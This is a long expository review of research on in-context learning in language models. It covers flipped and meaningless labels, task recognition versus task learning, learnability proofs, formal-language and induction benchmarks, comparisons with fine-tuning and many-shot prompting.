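Random labels are also a less decisive test than they seem, because when there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct. With the 5% error rate from the earlier list example, each correct label multiplies the odds of ordinary sentiment over reversed sentiment by 19, and each wrong label divides them by 19. If eight of the 16 labels are correct, the evidence cancels out and the prior decides. A model that took every label into account could therefore answer as if it had ignored them all. With ten wrong labels and six correct ones, though, such a model would need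 prior odds of more than 19⁴, or about 130,000 to one, to stay with ordinary sentiment. The small losses suggest that these models either had a very strong preference for the familiar mapping or gave each label little weight. Consistently wrong labels can show whether the preference has a limit.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

The table shows how four kinds of label separate task recognition from task learning.

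| Labels in the prompt | Label on "A wonderful film" | Task recognition alone predicts | Task learning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive | positive |
| Random | positive or negative | positive | nothing definite |
| Flipped | negative | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | a guess between foo and bar | foo |

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the demonstration labels on six two-label datasets, with 16 demonstrations per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the reversed mapping on more than three-quarters of the items. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to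 about chance, which means the flipped labels disrupted their usual answers but did not reverse them.

Further training to follow instructions made it harder for models to adopt flipped labels. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the version of PaLM with this training, never fell below chance, even when all the labels were flipped. This may matter for current systems, since developers now train nearly all of them to follow instructions.

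Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models did much worse than with ordinary labels, while the largest did only slightly worse. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored around chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but well above chance with 540 billion. In a test without any language, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and the label depended on which side of a hidden linear boundary it fell. The largest Codex model, a relative of GPT-3 trained on code, beat chance by 19 percentage points after 32 demonstrations. This is far from precise, but 32 examples only loosely determine a boundary in 16 dimensions, so even a good statistical method would make mistakes. The model is very unlikely to have recognised that particular boundary from its pretraining.

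Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and meaningless labels on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for the smallest models, by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 after eight demonstrations, and hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Accuracy with meaningless labels started lower but rose with both, and was well above accuracy with random labels in the largest models with 32 demonstrations. It rose much more slowly on tasks about whether one sentence follows from another than on sentiment tasks. Pan and colleagues concluded that small models can recognise tasks but only large ones learn them. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) followed both abilities through pretraining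 and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the largest GPT-3 model could use meaningless labels about as well as ordinary ones, but in Wei and colleagues' experiments it could not follow flipped labels. These results are compatible because pretraining gives a model a strong prior against calling a glowing review "negative" but not against calling it "foo". A model that can learn new mappings can therefore still fail the flipping test.

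A model that succeeds with meaningless labels may have learned less than the term "task learning" implies. It could recognise sentiment as the relevant distinction and then learn only which sentiment is called "foo". With two labels, there are only two possible assignments, so the model would be learning one bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that mapping the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining might count as an advanced form of task recognition.

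### Tests on newer models

All of these models date from 2019 to 2023, and the later evidence does not simply extend the trend with size. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of demonstrations tested. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed inverted labels on 51.6% of the items in one film-review dataset and 52.6% in another, which is roughly what guessing would give and similar to the GPT-3 result.

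But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports success with flipped labels, on tasks such as detecting hate speech, in models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. These models also use architectures that replace some or all of the attention layers. The number of weights is evidently not the only factor, and the stage of training may matter too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models with flipped labels on eight sentiment and topic datasets at various points in pretraining. The models frequently switched between following the prompt and using the usual labels. On one film-review dataset, small models kept to the usual labels throughout, while large ones often followed the prompt. The result of testing a single finished model may therefore depend on which behaviour it had when training stopped. None of these results settles how the strongest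 systems of late 2026 treat flipped labels.

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, avoided familiar tasks by building patterns out of random tokens. In one task, the model sees several short sequences of unrelated words, each followed by a repeat of the word in a certain position, and has to copy the word in the same position from a new sequence. The Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes, could detect and follow such patterns even though pretraining is very unlikely to have included these sequences. However, they did worse when the patterns contained rarer tokens, whereas a program executing a rule like "copy the second word" would do equally well with common and rare words. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but is not a symbolic algorithm.

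### Why identifying a task can be enough

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) offers a proof of how a handful of demonstrations can be enough if models mostly recognise tasks. The proof uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, a standard way to define successful learning. In this framework, a learner succeeds if, given enough examples, it has a high probability of coming within a small margin of the lowest possible error rate. Learning is efficient if the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the margin shrinks or the required probability rises.

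Their central assumption, much like that of Xie and colleagues, is that pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, with a hidden task behind each piece of text. The task in the prompt must be one of those in the mixture. The proof also needs some technical conditions:

- Pretraining has fitted the mixture closely, though not perfectly.
- Within a task, passages on either side of a line break are nearly independent.
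- Every token always has at least some minimum probability, and so does every task.
- The tasks are sufficiently different from one another.

Each demonstration is then evidence about which task generated the prompt. Its average strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of how many times more probable a demonstration is under the true task than under a rival. If this is 1 nat after correcting for the artificial joins between demonstrations, the odds against the rival grow by a factor of about e, or 2.7, with each demonstration and pass 1,000 to one after about seven. Once the true task dominates, the model predicts as it would for that task alone. Xie and colleagues had proved convergence only for an unlimited number of demonstrations and one special kind of mixture. Wies and colleagues covered finite prompts, imperfect pretraining and a much wider class of mixtures.

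Their result still holds if the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, because the inputs are enough to identify the task. They therefore say in-context learning is more about identifying the task than about learning it, and cite Min and colleagues' experiments in support.

The theorem is weaker evidence about real models than that conclusion may suggest. It covers only tasks already in the pretraining mixture, so the prompt only has to identify the task. It also requires tasks to differ sufficiently, which excludes the hardest cases. Suppose two tasks have the same inputs and differ only in a one-token answer, like "take the first item" and "take the smallest item". Since every token has probability at least c, a single answer can contribute at most log(1/c) to the divergence. The theorem requires more than that, so it does not cover such pairs, which are the ones an exact task most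 often depends on. Wies and colleagues also leave open whether models can learn tasks outside the pretraining mixture, but cite Wei and colleagues' results as a sign that they can learn some.

### Functions outside the training set

Researchers find it almost impossible to establish whether a task is outside the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. They have instead trained small transformers on mathematical functions, so that they know exactly what the training covered. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained the 9.5-million-weight design of Garg and colleagues on a mixture of two classes of linear function with 20 inputs. All 20 inputs affected the output in the dense class, but only two did in the sparse class.

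Given 16 demonstrations from either class, the network trained on both sparse and dense functions did about as well as one trained on that class alone, so it had learned to tell the classes apart. A network trained only on sparse functions did badly on dense ones, and vice versa.

Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a network on straight lines and sine waves of a single variable. It could continue either from a few points, but when they added a line to a wave, its predictions became erratic unless one of the two dominated. It also predicted poorly on waves with extreme frequencies. Only around 100 of the roughly one billion waves in its training had frequencies that far from the average. A person who knew both lines and waves would find their sum an obvious thing to try, but the network had apparently learned two separate classes without learning that they could be combined.

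Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained separate GPT-2 models from scratch on linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks. Each model reached almost zero error on new functions from its own class. On functions from another class, it behaved like the best fit available within its own class. For instance, the model trained on linear functions fitted a linear function to quadratic data. When they trained one model on all three classes and tested it on others, such as cubic functions, it did about as well as whichever single-class model suited the data best.

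They also questioned whether success with meaningless labels shows task learning. A model could simply copy the label of the most similar demonstration. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that this method can work without any language model. But the model needs a suitable measure of similarity, which Wang and colleagues argue comes from pretraining. They trained networks to compute a linear function and report the result with an arbitrary label. The more labels the training included, the better the networks handled new ones. But when the hidden function was quadratic, more varied labels in training did not help.

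A similar test on a real language model also gave a negative result. Wang and colleagues used as inputs the vectors that represent words in Llama-3-8B, and a random linear rule assigned each one to one of ten labels. The model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of demonstrations, though it did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the same input. A GPT-2 network trained on this kind of task could do it, so the task is possible for a transformer. However, the rule does not correspond to anything people would put into words, so the model's failure to find it is little evidence about rules that combine familiar ideas. Yadlowsky and colleagues express a related reservation about their own results, since it is unclear what would count as a class of functions, or a combination of two, in natural language.

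### Memorised tasks and general strategies

Garg and colleagues' regression experiments showed that training on a limited set of tasks can produce a strategy that works beyond them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) examined when this happens. They trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks drawn from a wider distribution, then compared the transformers' predictions with those of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor allows only for the tasks in the training set, while the generalising predictor allows for every task in the wider distribution.

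One of their three settings involves drawing balls from urns. Suppose that training included only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and that six of the first ten balls from a new urn are red. The generalising predictor uses the same formula as the Bayesian in the earlier coin example, which gives a probability of (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.58, that the next ball is red. The memorising predictor assigns the 90% urn 81 times the probability of the other and predicts red with probability 0.89. If 60% of later draws are also red, the probability it assigns to the 90% urn will rise further.

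When there were few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, and when there were many, like the generalising one. In between, they first generalised and then, with more training, went over to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks, and C is the extra complexity of storing them all. The constants α and γ, and another inside C, are fitted to the data. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the general strategy. Later, the memorising predictor's accumulated advantage outweighs it, unless there are so many tasks that C is very large. With only these three constants fitted, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely in all three settings, with a mean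 R² of 0.97 in linear regression.

Wider networks memorised more, which seems to contradict the finding that larger language models follow the prompt more readily. This may be because Wurgaft and colleagues' networks saw the same tasks repeatedly, whereas text contains many patterns that occur only a few times. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, showed in theory and in small experiments that models tend to use answers stored in their weights for cases that repeat often, and answers from the context when cases are rare and varied. When they fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data, its in-context learning got worse.

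Two papers from late 2026 also found that the general strategy appears before the memorising one. Cagnetta (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial documents about 512 topics. Its predictions first improved on both old and new topics, approaching the add-one rule from the urn example, and it later specialised in the topics it knew. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same order when they trained kernel machines, a much simpler kind of learner, on linear regression. In their analysis, the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, because the learner captures the broad statistics of the training tasks before the details that identify individual tasks. A network may therefore generalise to new tasks because it has not finished memorising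 the old ones, rather than because it has discovered a general method, though its predictions are the same either way.

### Is recognition a form of induction?

Even if demonstrations only ever selected among familiar tasks, language models could still be doing induction. On the Bayesian account, induction means shifting probability among hypotheses the reasoner already has. A doctor who infers from a patient's symptoms which known disease the patient has is reasoning inductively. Similarly, people who infer the rule "take the first item" from a few lists already knew what a first item was.

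It matters more which evidence the model uses to select a task. In Min and colleagues' experiments, models relied mostly on the subject matter and format of the demonstrations, and little on the pairing of inputs with labels, which is the only evidence about the rule itself. Inferring which task the user has in mind in this way gives little support to the claim that models infer rules. There is more support in another experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which Llama-3-8B classified sentences by sentiment, type or location, with meaningless strings as labels. The sentences could be sorted in any of these ways, so only the pairing showed which one applied. As demonstrations accumulated, the model's answers increasingly fitted the right criterion. All three criteria were presumably familiar from pretraining, but choosing between them on the evidence of the pairs is induction on most accounts.

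Whether a task counts as familiar or new also depends on how finely one divides tasks. A network that finds the coefficients of an unseen linear function has recognised the class and learned the function. If the classes are broad enough, or if a model can combine them freely, recognition could cover most of what people mean by learning a rule. The line-plus-wave experiment is evidence against free combination in one small network, but it doesn't settle whether language models can do it.

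The evidence for recognition is therefore evidence against the stronger claim that a model can learn any rule if the demonstrations are clear enough. This limit causes the most trouble when the required rule is close to a familiar one. Suppose the demonstrations round numbers to the nearest whole number but round halves down, so that 2.5 becomes 2. Ordinary rounding fits every demonstration that does not involve a half. A model with a strong prior for ordinary rounding could treat one or two demonstrations with halves as errors, then get nearly every test item right while getting every half wrong.

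## How exactly do models learn a strictly defined task from examples?

When a task resembles something in the pretraining data, as film reviews and ordinary rounding do, it is hard to tell what the model learned from its demonstrations. For a cleaner test, researchers use formal tasks, whose rules they can write as a small program or grammar. A formal language, for example, is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 0s. The experimenter knows the rule, and a program can check whether a string belongs to the language and generate as many new strings as the experiment needs. Those particular strings are probably not in the model's pretraining data, though descriptions of the better-known rules may well be.

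Formal languages also form a hierarchy based on the memory needed to recognise them. A finite-state automaton reads a string once, from left to right, and its only memory is its current state, one of a fixed number. Two states are enough for the example above, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A pushdown automaton also has a stack, a pile of symbols where it can read only the top one. This lets it check whether the part of a string after a marker is the reverse of the part before it.

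### Nine tasks with known rules

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), one of the largest studies of this kind, tested four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter left out reasoning models because the experimenter cannot control their chains of thought.

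Some prompts contained only demonstrations. Others added a description of the task, the code that had generated the strings, or an instruction that the model had improved by trying versions on training data. Chain-of-thought prompts gave worked steps for each demonstration. In a further test, de Wynter replaced the description with nonsense such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" and left the demonstrations unchanged.

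He also gave 5% of the items the wrong label to guard against memorised answers, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would score about 95%. The table gives the best average over the models for each task, first with any of the ordinary prompts and then with the nonsense text.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Best average, ordinary prompts | Best average, nonsense text |
|---|---|---|---|
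| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 92% |
| Hamiltonian path | Does the path visit every point of a graph exactly once? | 89% | 68% |
| Vending machine, checking | Is the final balance correct? | 81% | 78% |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 80% |
| Maze, completing | Do these moves join two parts of a route? | 77% | 74% |
| Stack | Do these operations turn one string into another? | 73% | 56% |
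| Maze, solving | Do these moves lead from start to exit? | 63% | 54% |
| Reversal | Is the second part the first part reversed? | 61% | 51% |
| Vending machine, sums | What is the final balance? | 16% | 8% |

Guessing would give about 50% on every task except the last, where the answer is a number. So the models solved pattern matching, learned something about most of the others, and did little better than chance on reversal.

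The first column of scores is a poor measure of induction, because most of the prompts behind it contain the rule. For instance, the parity description states that the label is 1 if the number of zeros is even. Chain-of-thought prompts and prompts with code also state the rule, and these three kinds of prompt produced the best average in seven of the nine tasks. Demonstrations alone did best only on maze completion. The scores are also the highest from dozens of combinations of prompt and number of demonstrations, so they are somewhat optimistic.

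The nonsense column is more informative because the models could learn about the task only from the demonstrations. On pattern matching, parity, checking a balance and completing a maze, they did about as well as with a real description, so they evidently picked up something from the labelled strings that distinguishes the two classes. But on reversal and maze solving, the models learned almost nothing from the demonstrations. Their scores were also low with ordinary prompts, so being told the rule did not help much either.

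De Wynter explains the success of the nonsense prompts with a Bayesian argument. If the instruction and each demonstration contribute one factor to the probability of an answer, and all the factors carry similar weight, the instruction matters less as demonstrations are added. The argument relies heavily on the assumption of similar weight. But a clear statement of the rule ought to carry more weight than any one labelled string, and the models did much better on the stack and Hamiltonian tasks with the description than without it.

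Even the better scores fall short of precise behaviour. Because 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers a share a of the strings correctly agrees with 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) of the labels. The 94% for pattern matching therefore corresponds to about 99% correct answers, and the 80% for parity to about 83%. If errors are independent, a model that is right 83% of the time gets ten strings in a row right about one time in six.

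### How much did more demonstrations help?

Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations for every ordinary kind of prompt, and the best averages mostly came with 50 or 100 demonstrations. It rose about twice as steeply for prompts with only demonstrations as for prompts that also had a description, which had less room to improve. Differences between the four models also shrank as demonstrations were added. De Wynter points out that many earlier studies, whether their results were good or bad, had used far fewer demonstrations.

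Some of this improvement came from learning the answer format rather than the task itself. De Wynter scored every reply in the wrong format as an error. Average accuracy on a maze-completion task was 9% with two demonstrations and no instruction, far below chance, so most of the replies must have been unusable. It rose to 77% with 100 demonstrations. When he excluded badly formatted replies, accuracy still rose with more demonstrations, though slightly more slowly, so format explains only a small part of the overall trend.

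Leaving them out also shows how little the models learned in a typical set-up. The average for each kind of prompt, across all tasks and numbers of demonstrations, was between 53% and 58%, which is close to chance. GPT-4o with demonstrations alone averaged 47% on the eight yes-or-no tasks, and 48% when every demonstration had the same label. De Wynter takes this as a sign that the balance of labels hardly matters. But a program that always repeated the one label it had seen would score about 50%, so these averages cannot show whether GPT-4o learned as much from single-label demonstrations as from ordinary ones.

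The order of the demonstrations made little difference, although other researchers had found that it mattered with shorter prompts. Drawing new demonstrations for every question lowered GPT-4o's average from 48% to 43%. De Wynter also trained simpler methods (decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and a small neural network) on 2,000 examples of five of the tasks. The best of these methods beat the language models' average on parity, reversal and checking a balance. On parity, the neural network reached 95%, the same score a perfect rule would get. However, the best single language model beat the simpler methods on the other four tasks after seeing at most 100 demonstrations.

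Pretraining clearly contributed to this efficiency, even on strings that contained no ordinary language. A small Qwen 2 model with random weights replied with gibberish and scored zero on all five tasks that de Wynter tried. The trained version gave usable answers and was right on 61.6% of parity items and 73.5% of pattern-matching items after 20 demonstrations.

### Does learning require success on any kind of input?

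De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but a weak one. This depends on a definition of learning that differs from the standard one. The standard definition comes from the PAC framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and which Wies and colleagues used in their proof about task recognition. Let c be the true rule and h the rule that a learner arrives at from n examples drawn from a distribution P. If some available rule is perfect, the learner succeeds when

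Pr[ Pr(h(x) ≠ c(x), x drawn from P) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerated error rate, and δ is the tolerated risk of exceeding that rate because of unlucky examples. A class of rules is PAC-learnable if some learner can stay within these limits for every rule in the class, every distribution P and any small ε and δ, using a manageable number of examples. The examples and the test items must come from the same distribution.

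De Wynter drops this last condition. On his definition, a learner that has seen examples from P must also have a low error rate on items from any other distribution Q over the same inputs. The lists of numbers from the first section show why this is harder. If every list in the prompt is in ascending order, the examples fit both "take the first item" and "take the smallest item". Either rule could be the true one, so no learner can be sure of a low error rate on lists in random order. Under the standard definition, a learner succeeds with either rule, because both give the right answer on ascending lists.

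So a system that fails the stronger test may still have learned. The simpler methods in de Wynter's comparison also got worse under distribution shift, on every task except parity, and nobody doubts that a decision tree learns from data. His requirement makes more sense as a standard of reliability than as a test of learning. Someone who needs an exact rule to hold on every input also cares about inputs unlike the demonstrations, and can reasonably expect a model to handle them if the demonstrations identify the rule or the prompt states it.

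His experiments measured this with five test sets for each task, one from the same distribution as the demonstrations and four from increasingly different ones. He varied the distribution by changing the probabilities with which an automaton moved between states as it generated a string. On several tasks this also made the strings longer, and those for reversal grew from an average of 86 characters to 567. Accuracy fell with every ordinary kind of prompt, and it fell most with chain-of-thought.

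The falls in accuracy were mostly small, though. Averaged over tasks, a model's accuracy with a given prompt usually varied by only about one percentage point across the five test sets, but it varied by four points for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought. The small variation may not indicate robustness, because a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Reversal showed the steepest fall on average. In that task, a longer string makes the two halves harder to compare, even for a system that has learned exactly what to compare.

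De Wynter also considered it significant that similar tasks gave very different results. For instance, a finite-state automaton can do both pattern matching and maze solving, yet the best averages on the two tasks were 31 points apart. However, tasks in the same category can differ in difficulty. An automaton that looks for "abcabb" needs only a few states, whereas one that checks a route has to track a position in a two-dimensional maze. A language model also receives the maze as several hundred characters of text, and must work out which character is above which.

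### Comparison with fine-tuning

If demonstrations in a prompt teach a model a formal language only partly, changing its weights through fine-tuning might teach it better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 18 open base models, which had 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions.

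Their languages come from probabilistic grammars. Such a grammar starts from a single symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols according to rules, choosing at random where there are several options, until only letters or digits are left. In one of the grammars, the symbol A10 becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and A11 becomes either "6 5" or "6 4 5". Higher-level symbols determine the order in which such pieces appear. The prompt consisted of strings from the language with separators between them, without instructions or labels.

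Without labels, there is no answer to mark right or wrong. Ghosh and colleagues show that the obvious alternative, measuring loss on new strings from the language, can mislead. As the number of examples grew, the models' loss also fell on strings that broke the rules slightly. A model might have learned only that the strings consist of digits and follow a rough pattern. They therefore introduced a discriminative test.

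1. Take new strings from the language, and make a single random edit to such strings so that they no longer belong to it. In the grammar above, a 6 is always followed by a 5 or a 4, so changing the 5 after a 6 into another 6 would do.
2. Compute the model's loss on both sets of strings.
3. Measure how well the loss separates the two sets. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that a random string from the language has a lower loss than a random altered one. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect separation.

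The test also makes the comparison between fine-tuning and prompting fair. They affect the overall level of the loss in different ways, but the test only compares correct and incorrect strings under the same conditions.

After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. Scores for in-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the most that fit into every model's context window, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78, Llama 2 scored 0.77, and Llama 3 scored 0.59. Larger and newer models did not always score higher, since the 7-billion-weight Mistral did better than the 12-billion one and Llama 2 did better than Llama 3. Given the same number of strings, most models scored higher with fine-tuning than in context, and the gap grew as strings were added, though Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B did nearly as well in context.

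Fine-tuning and in-context learning used the same strings, but fine-tuning went through them up to 50 times. Ghosh and colleagues then used the result from the best point in training. When they repeated the strings in the prompt, in-context learning got worse. Fine-tuning can thus get more out of a fixed set of examples, but it requires a separate training run.

Ghosh and colleagues also kept a grammar the same but replaced its digits with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining. Qwen-2.5-7B's in-context learning was at its worst with these tokens, while fine-tuning suffered much less. Niu and colleagues had found a similar weakness for rare tokens in copying tasks.

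Fine-tuning lost its advantage when Ghosh and colleagues changed up to five rules of the grammar, one after another, and tested the models on strings from the altered versions. Both methods did about equally well, and succeeded only on the version closest to the original. Ghosh and colleagues call this out-of-distribution generalisation, but they change the rule itself, whereas in de Wynter's distribution shift the rule stays the same and the inputs change. The first alteration, for example, replaces "1 2 3" with "1 3 2", which the original grammar never produces. A model that had learned the original perfectly should treat such a string as a mistake, so a low score on the altered languages isn't evidence of poor learning. If anything, the good score on the closest version suggests that the models had learned the original somewhat loosely, or that one changed rule left enough of each string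 intact.

### When the examples are guaranteed to be enough

Neither study proves that its demonstrations are enough to identify the rule, but a rough calculation suggests that de Wynter's were for parity. Suppose the strings have 17 characters and the label depends on whether the number of zeros in some set of positions is even. There are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, such sets. Each correctly labelled random string rules out about half of the remaining sets, so about 20 strings should leave only one. If 5% of the labels are wrong, it might take 30 or 40. However, the strings were not fully random, and a model might also consider other kinds of rule.

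Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, designed a test that removes this uncertainty. The model has to find a function that rewrites one string into another, from a list of input-output pairs. The functions are among the simplest in the standard hierarchy of such functions, because what happens to a character depends only on its immediate surroundings. A number k, the window, sets how far these extend. There are three classes:

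- In input strictly local functions, the change to a character depends on the k − 1 input characters before it.
- In left output strictly local functions, it depends on the last k − 1 characters of the output so far.
- In right output strictly local functions, it depends on the k − 1 output characters that follow, as if the function worked through the string from right to left.

The rule "change b to a if it comes after ba", with a window of three, can give two different outputs for the input babab. If "after ba" refers to the input, both the second and the third b change, and the output is baaaa. If it refers to the output, the second b still changes, but the third then comes after aa and stays b, so the output is baaab.

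For the input-based class, a limited list of pairs is enough. If only the characters within a window of three can affect the result, a list of all strings of up to three characters, with their outputs, covers every situation that can arise. With the letters a and b, there are only 14 such strings, not counting the empty one. Learning theorists have proved similar guarantees for the other two classes and found algorithms that recover the function from such a list in a reasonable time. The guarantee holds only if the learner knows the class and the window, so Hua and colleagues gave the models both, along with the alphabet.

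They asked the models to reason step by step and then write the shortest set of rules that produces the pairs. Their main measure, compatibility, is the share of problems in which the model's rules reproduce every pair in the prompt. A model could satisfy it by writing a separate rule for each pair, but rules that keep to the window and reproduce the full list for an input-based function must also be right on every other string. Recall, a more lenient measure, is the share of the true rules that the model found.

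The strongest of the six models was o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. The table gives its compatibility for functions with four letters and three rules when the prompt contained twice the minimum number of pairs.

| Class | Window of 2 | Window of 3 | Window of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input strictly local | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Left output strictly local | 100% | 70% | 10% |
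| Right output strictly local | 100% | 50% | 30% |

Each cell covers only ten functions, so 10% means a single success, and the differences between the classes could easily be due to chance. The effect of the window is much too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o solved two of the 30 functions with a window of two and none with larger windows. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini scored between 50% and 80% with a window of two and zero with a window of four. o3-mini solved no functions with five letters, a window of five and four or five rules.

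A larger window makes the search harder because the prompt needs more examples and there are more possible rule sets. For four letters and a window of four, the minimum list for an input-based function has 340 pairs, and the prompts here had about 680, twice the minimum. Hua and colleagues count 560 ways to choose three situations in which a character might change if the window is two, and about 2.8 million if it is four.

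The models often found some of a function's rules but not all of them. At a window of four, o3-mini found between 63% and 73% of the true rules, depending on the class, while GPT-4o found 10% to 17%. A function with three rules is correct only if all three rules are, so a model with fairly good recall can still have almost no compatible answers. In an analysis of three models' errors, the models usually missed a rule altogether or stated it too generally, and rarely gave the wrong change for the right condition.

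Hua and colleagues conclude that even advanced models lack basic inductive ability. The results support this for the older models, which failed on many of even the smallest problems. For o3-mini, which solved nearly all the small problems, the results support only the narrower claim that it fails when the number of pairs and possible rules is large. A person without pen and paper would surely fail on those problems too, though a short program would not. The test also requires a written set of rules, so it cannot show whether a model that failed could still have predicted the output for a new string.

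The same limits may not hold for the systems of late 2026, which are far more capable than o3-mini. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) gives partial evidence on this, using a benchmark that covers a broad range of tasks on automata and formal languages. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, averaged 20.0% accuracy on the benchmark, about twice GPT-4o's 9.6%. The benchmark measures formal reasoning in general, so low scores don't necessarily mean that a model failed to learn from examples.

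### Do more demonstrations close the gap?

Context windows are now far larger than GPT-3's, often 128,000 tokens or more, which allows many-shot learning, where one prompt contains hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. According to de Wynter, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that extra demonstrations improved results on problems with and without natural language, though mainly in a single model. On many of the tasks, however, continuing to add demonstrations did not always help.

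In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested whether long prompts help models infer rules specifically. They took 693 functions from collections of introductory programming exercises, had GPT-4o write code to generate suitable inputs, and ran the functions to get the outputs. A model saw between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs and had to give the exact output for a new input, usually a slightly harder one with larger numbers or longer lists. It could reason in writing before answering.

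The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, stayed below 70% accuracy, and most, including GPT-4o, stayed below 40%. Most models stopped improving at 256 demonstrations or earlier. Beyond 512, some prompts no longer fitted into a context window of 128,000 tokens, which explains part of the later decline. The scores would have been lower if Yan and colleagues had kept the problems that five models of the time had failed completely.

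A lack of information is unlikely to explain the early plateau. If a function has an exception that applies to 1% of inputs, eight random demonstrations have about an 8% chance of including at least one such case, while 256 have a 92% chance. Long prompts should therefore help with the details that short ones miss, and 256 demonstrations will cover nearly everything that most functions in beginners' exercises do. Some functions may still have conditions so rare that even 2,048 random inputs do not trigger them.

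Ghosh and colleagues also saw a plateau with their grammars. They put up to 1,536 strings, about 77,000 tokens, into the prompt and compared the loss on new strings with the loss on strings already in the prompt. The loss on the repeated strings should be lower, since the model could copy them. In most models the two losses became equal, and adding more strings after that didn't help. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both accept 128,000 tokens, the loss rose again as the prompt approached that limit. Llama 2 and the OPT models reached their context limits before they plateaued, so longer prompts might have helped them.

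In *InductionBench*, average compatibility fell steeply as Hua and colleagues increased the number of pairs from the minimum to five times the minimum, and it was close to zero at four and five times. Longer prompts alone do not explain the drop, because repeating the minimum list several times lowered scores much less than adding new pairs did. Having more pairs to reproduce does not fully explain it either. For input-based functions, a rule set within the window that fits the minimum list fits every possible pair, so extra pairs would not lower the score of a model that had found the rules. The extra pairs must have made the rules harder to find, or led the models to propose rules that did not keep to the window.

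Yan and colleagues attribute the plateau in their results to attention. As the number of demonstrations grows, attention is spread over many that add nothing instead of being concentrated on the few most informative ones. An ideal Bayesian learner would not have this problem. If this explanation is right, a user with a thousand examples may do better to include only the fifty that distinguish the intended rule from the most similar alternatives.

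## Does a correct answer show that the model has found the rule?

Most of the experiments so far scored only a model's outputs, while *InductionBench* scored only the rules a model wrote. Several groups have asked the same models for both, and often found that a model could do one well but not the other.

### Stating a function and computing it

Liu and colleagues made this comparison with 40 linear functions of the form y = ax + b, where a and b were whole numbers from −20 to 20. Each prompt contained five input-output pairs, more than enough to identify a line. In one condition, the model had to give the output for a new input directly, and in another it had to write down the function.

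Wrong answers are poor evidence that a model cannot find the rule. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo got only 30% of the answers right from the pairs alone, but 96% when Liu and colleagues added the true function to the prompt. It could also find the function itself. When it proposed several functions, the best-scoring one was right so consistently that Liu and colleagues could not compute a correlation between right functions and right answers. A direct answer requires the model to find the slope and intercept and apply them before it writes a digit, whereas writing down the function only requires finding them.

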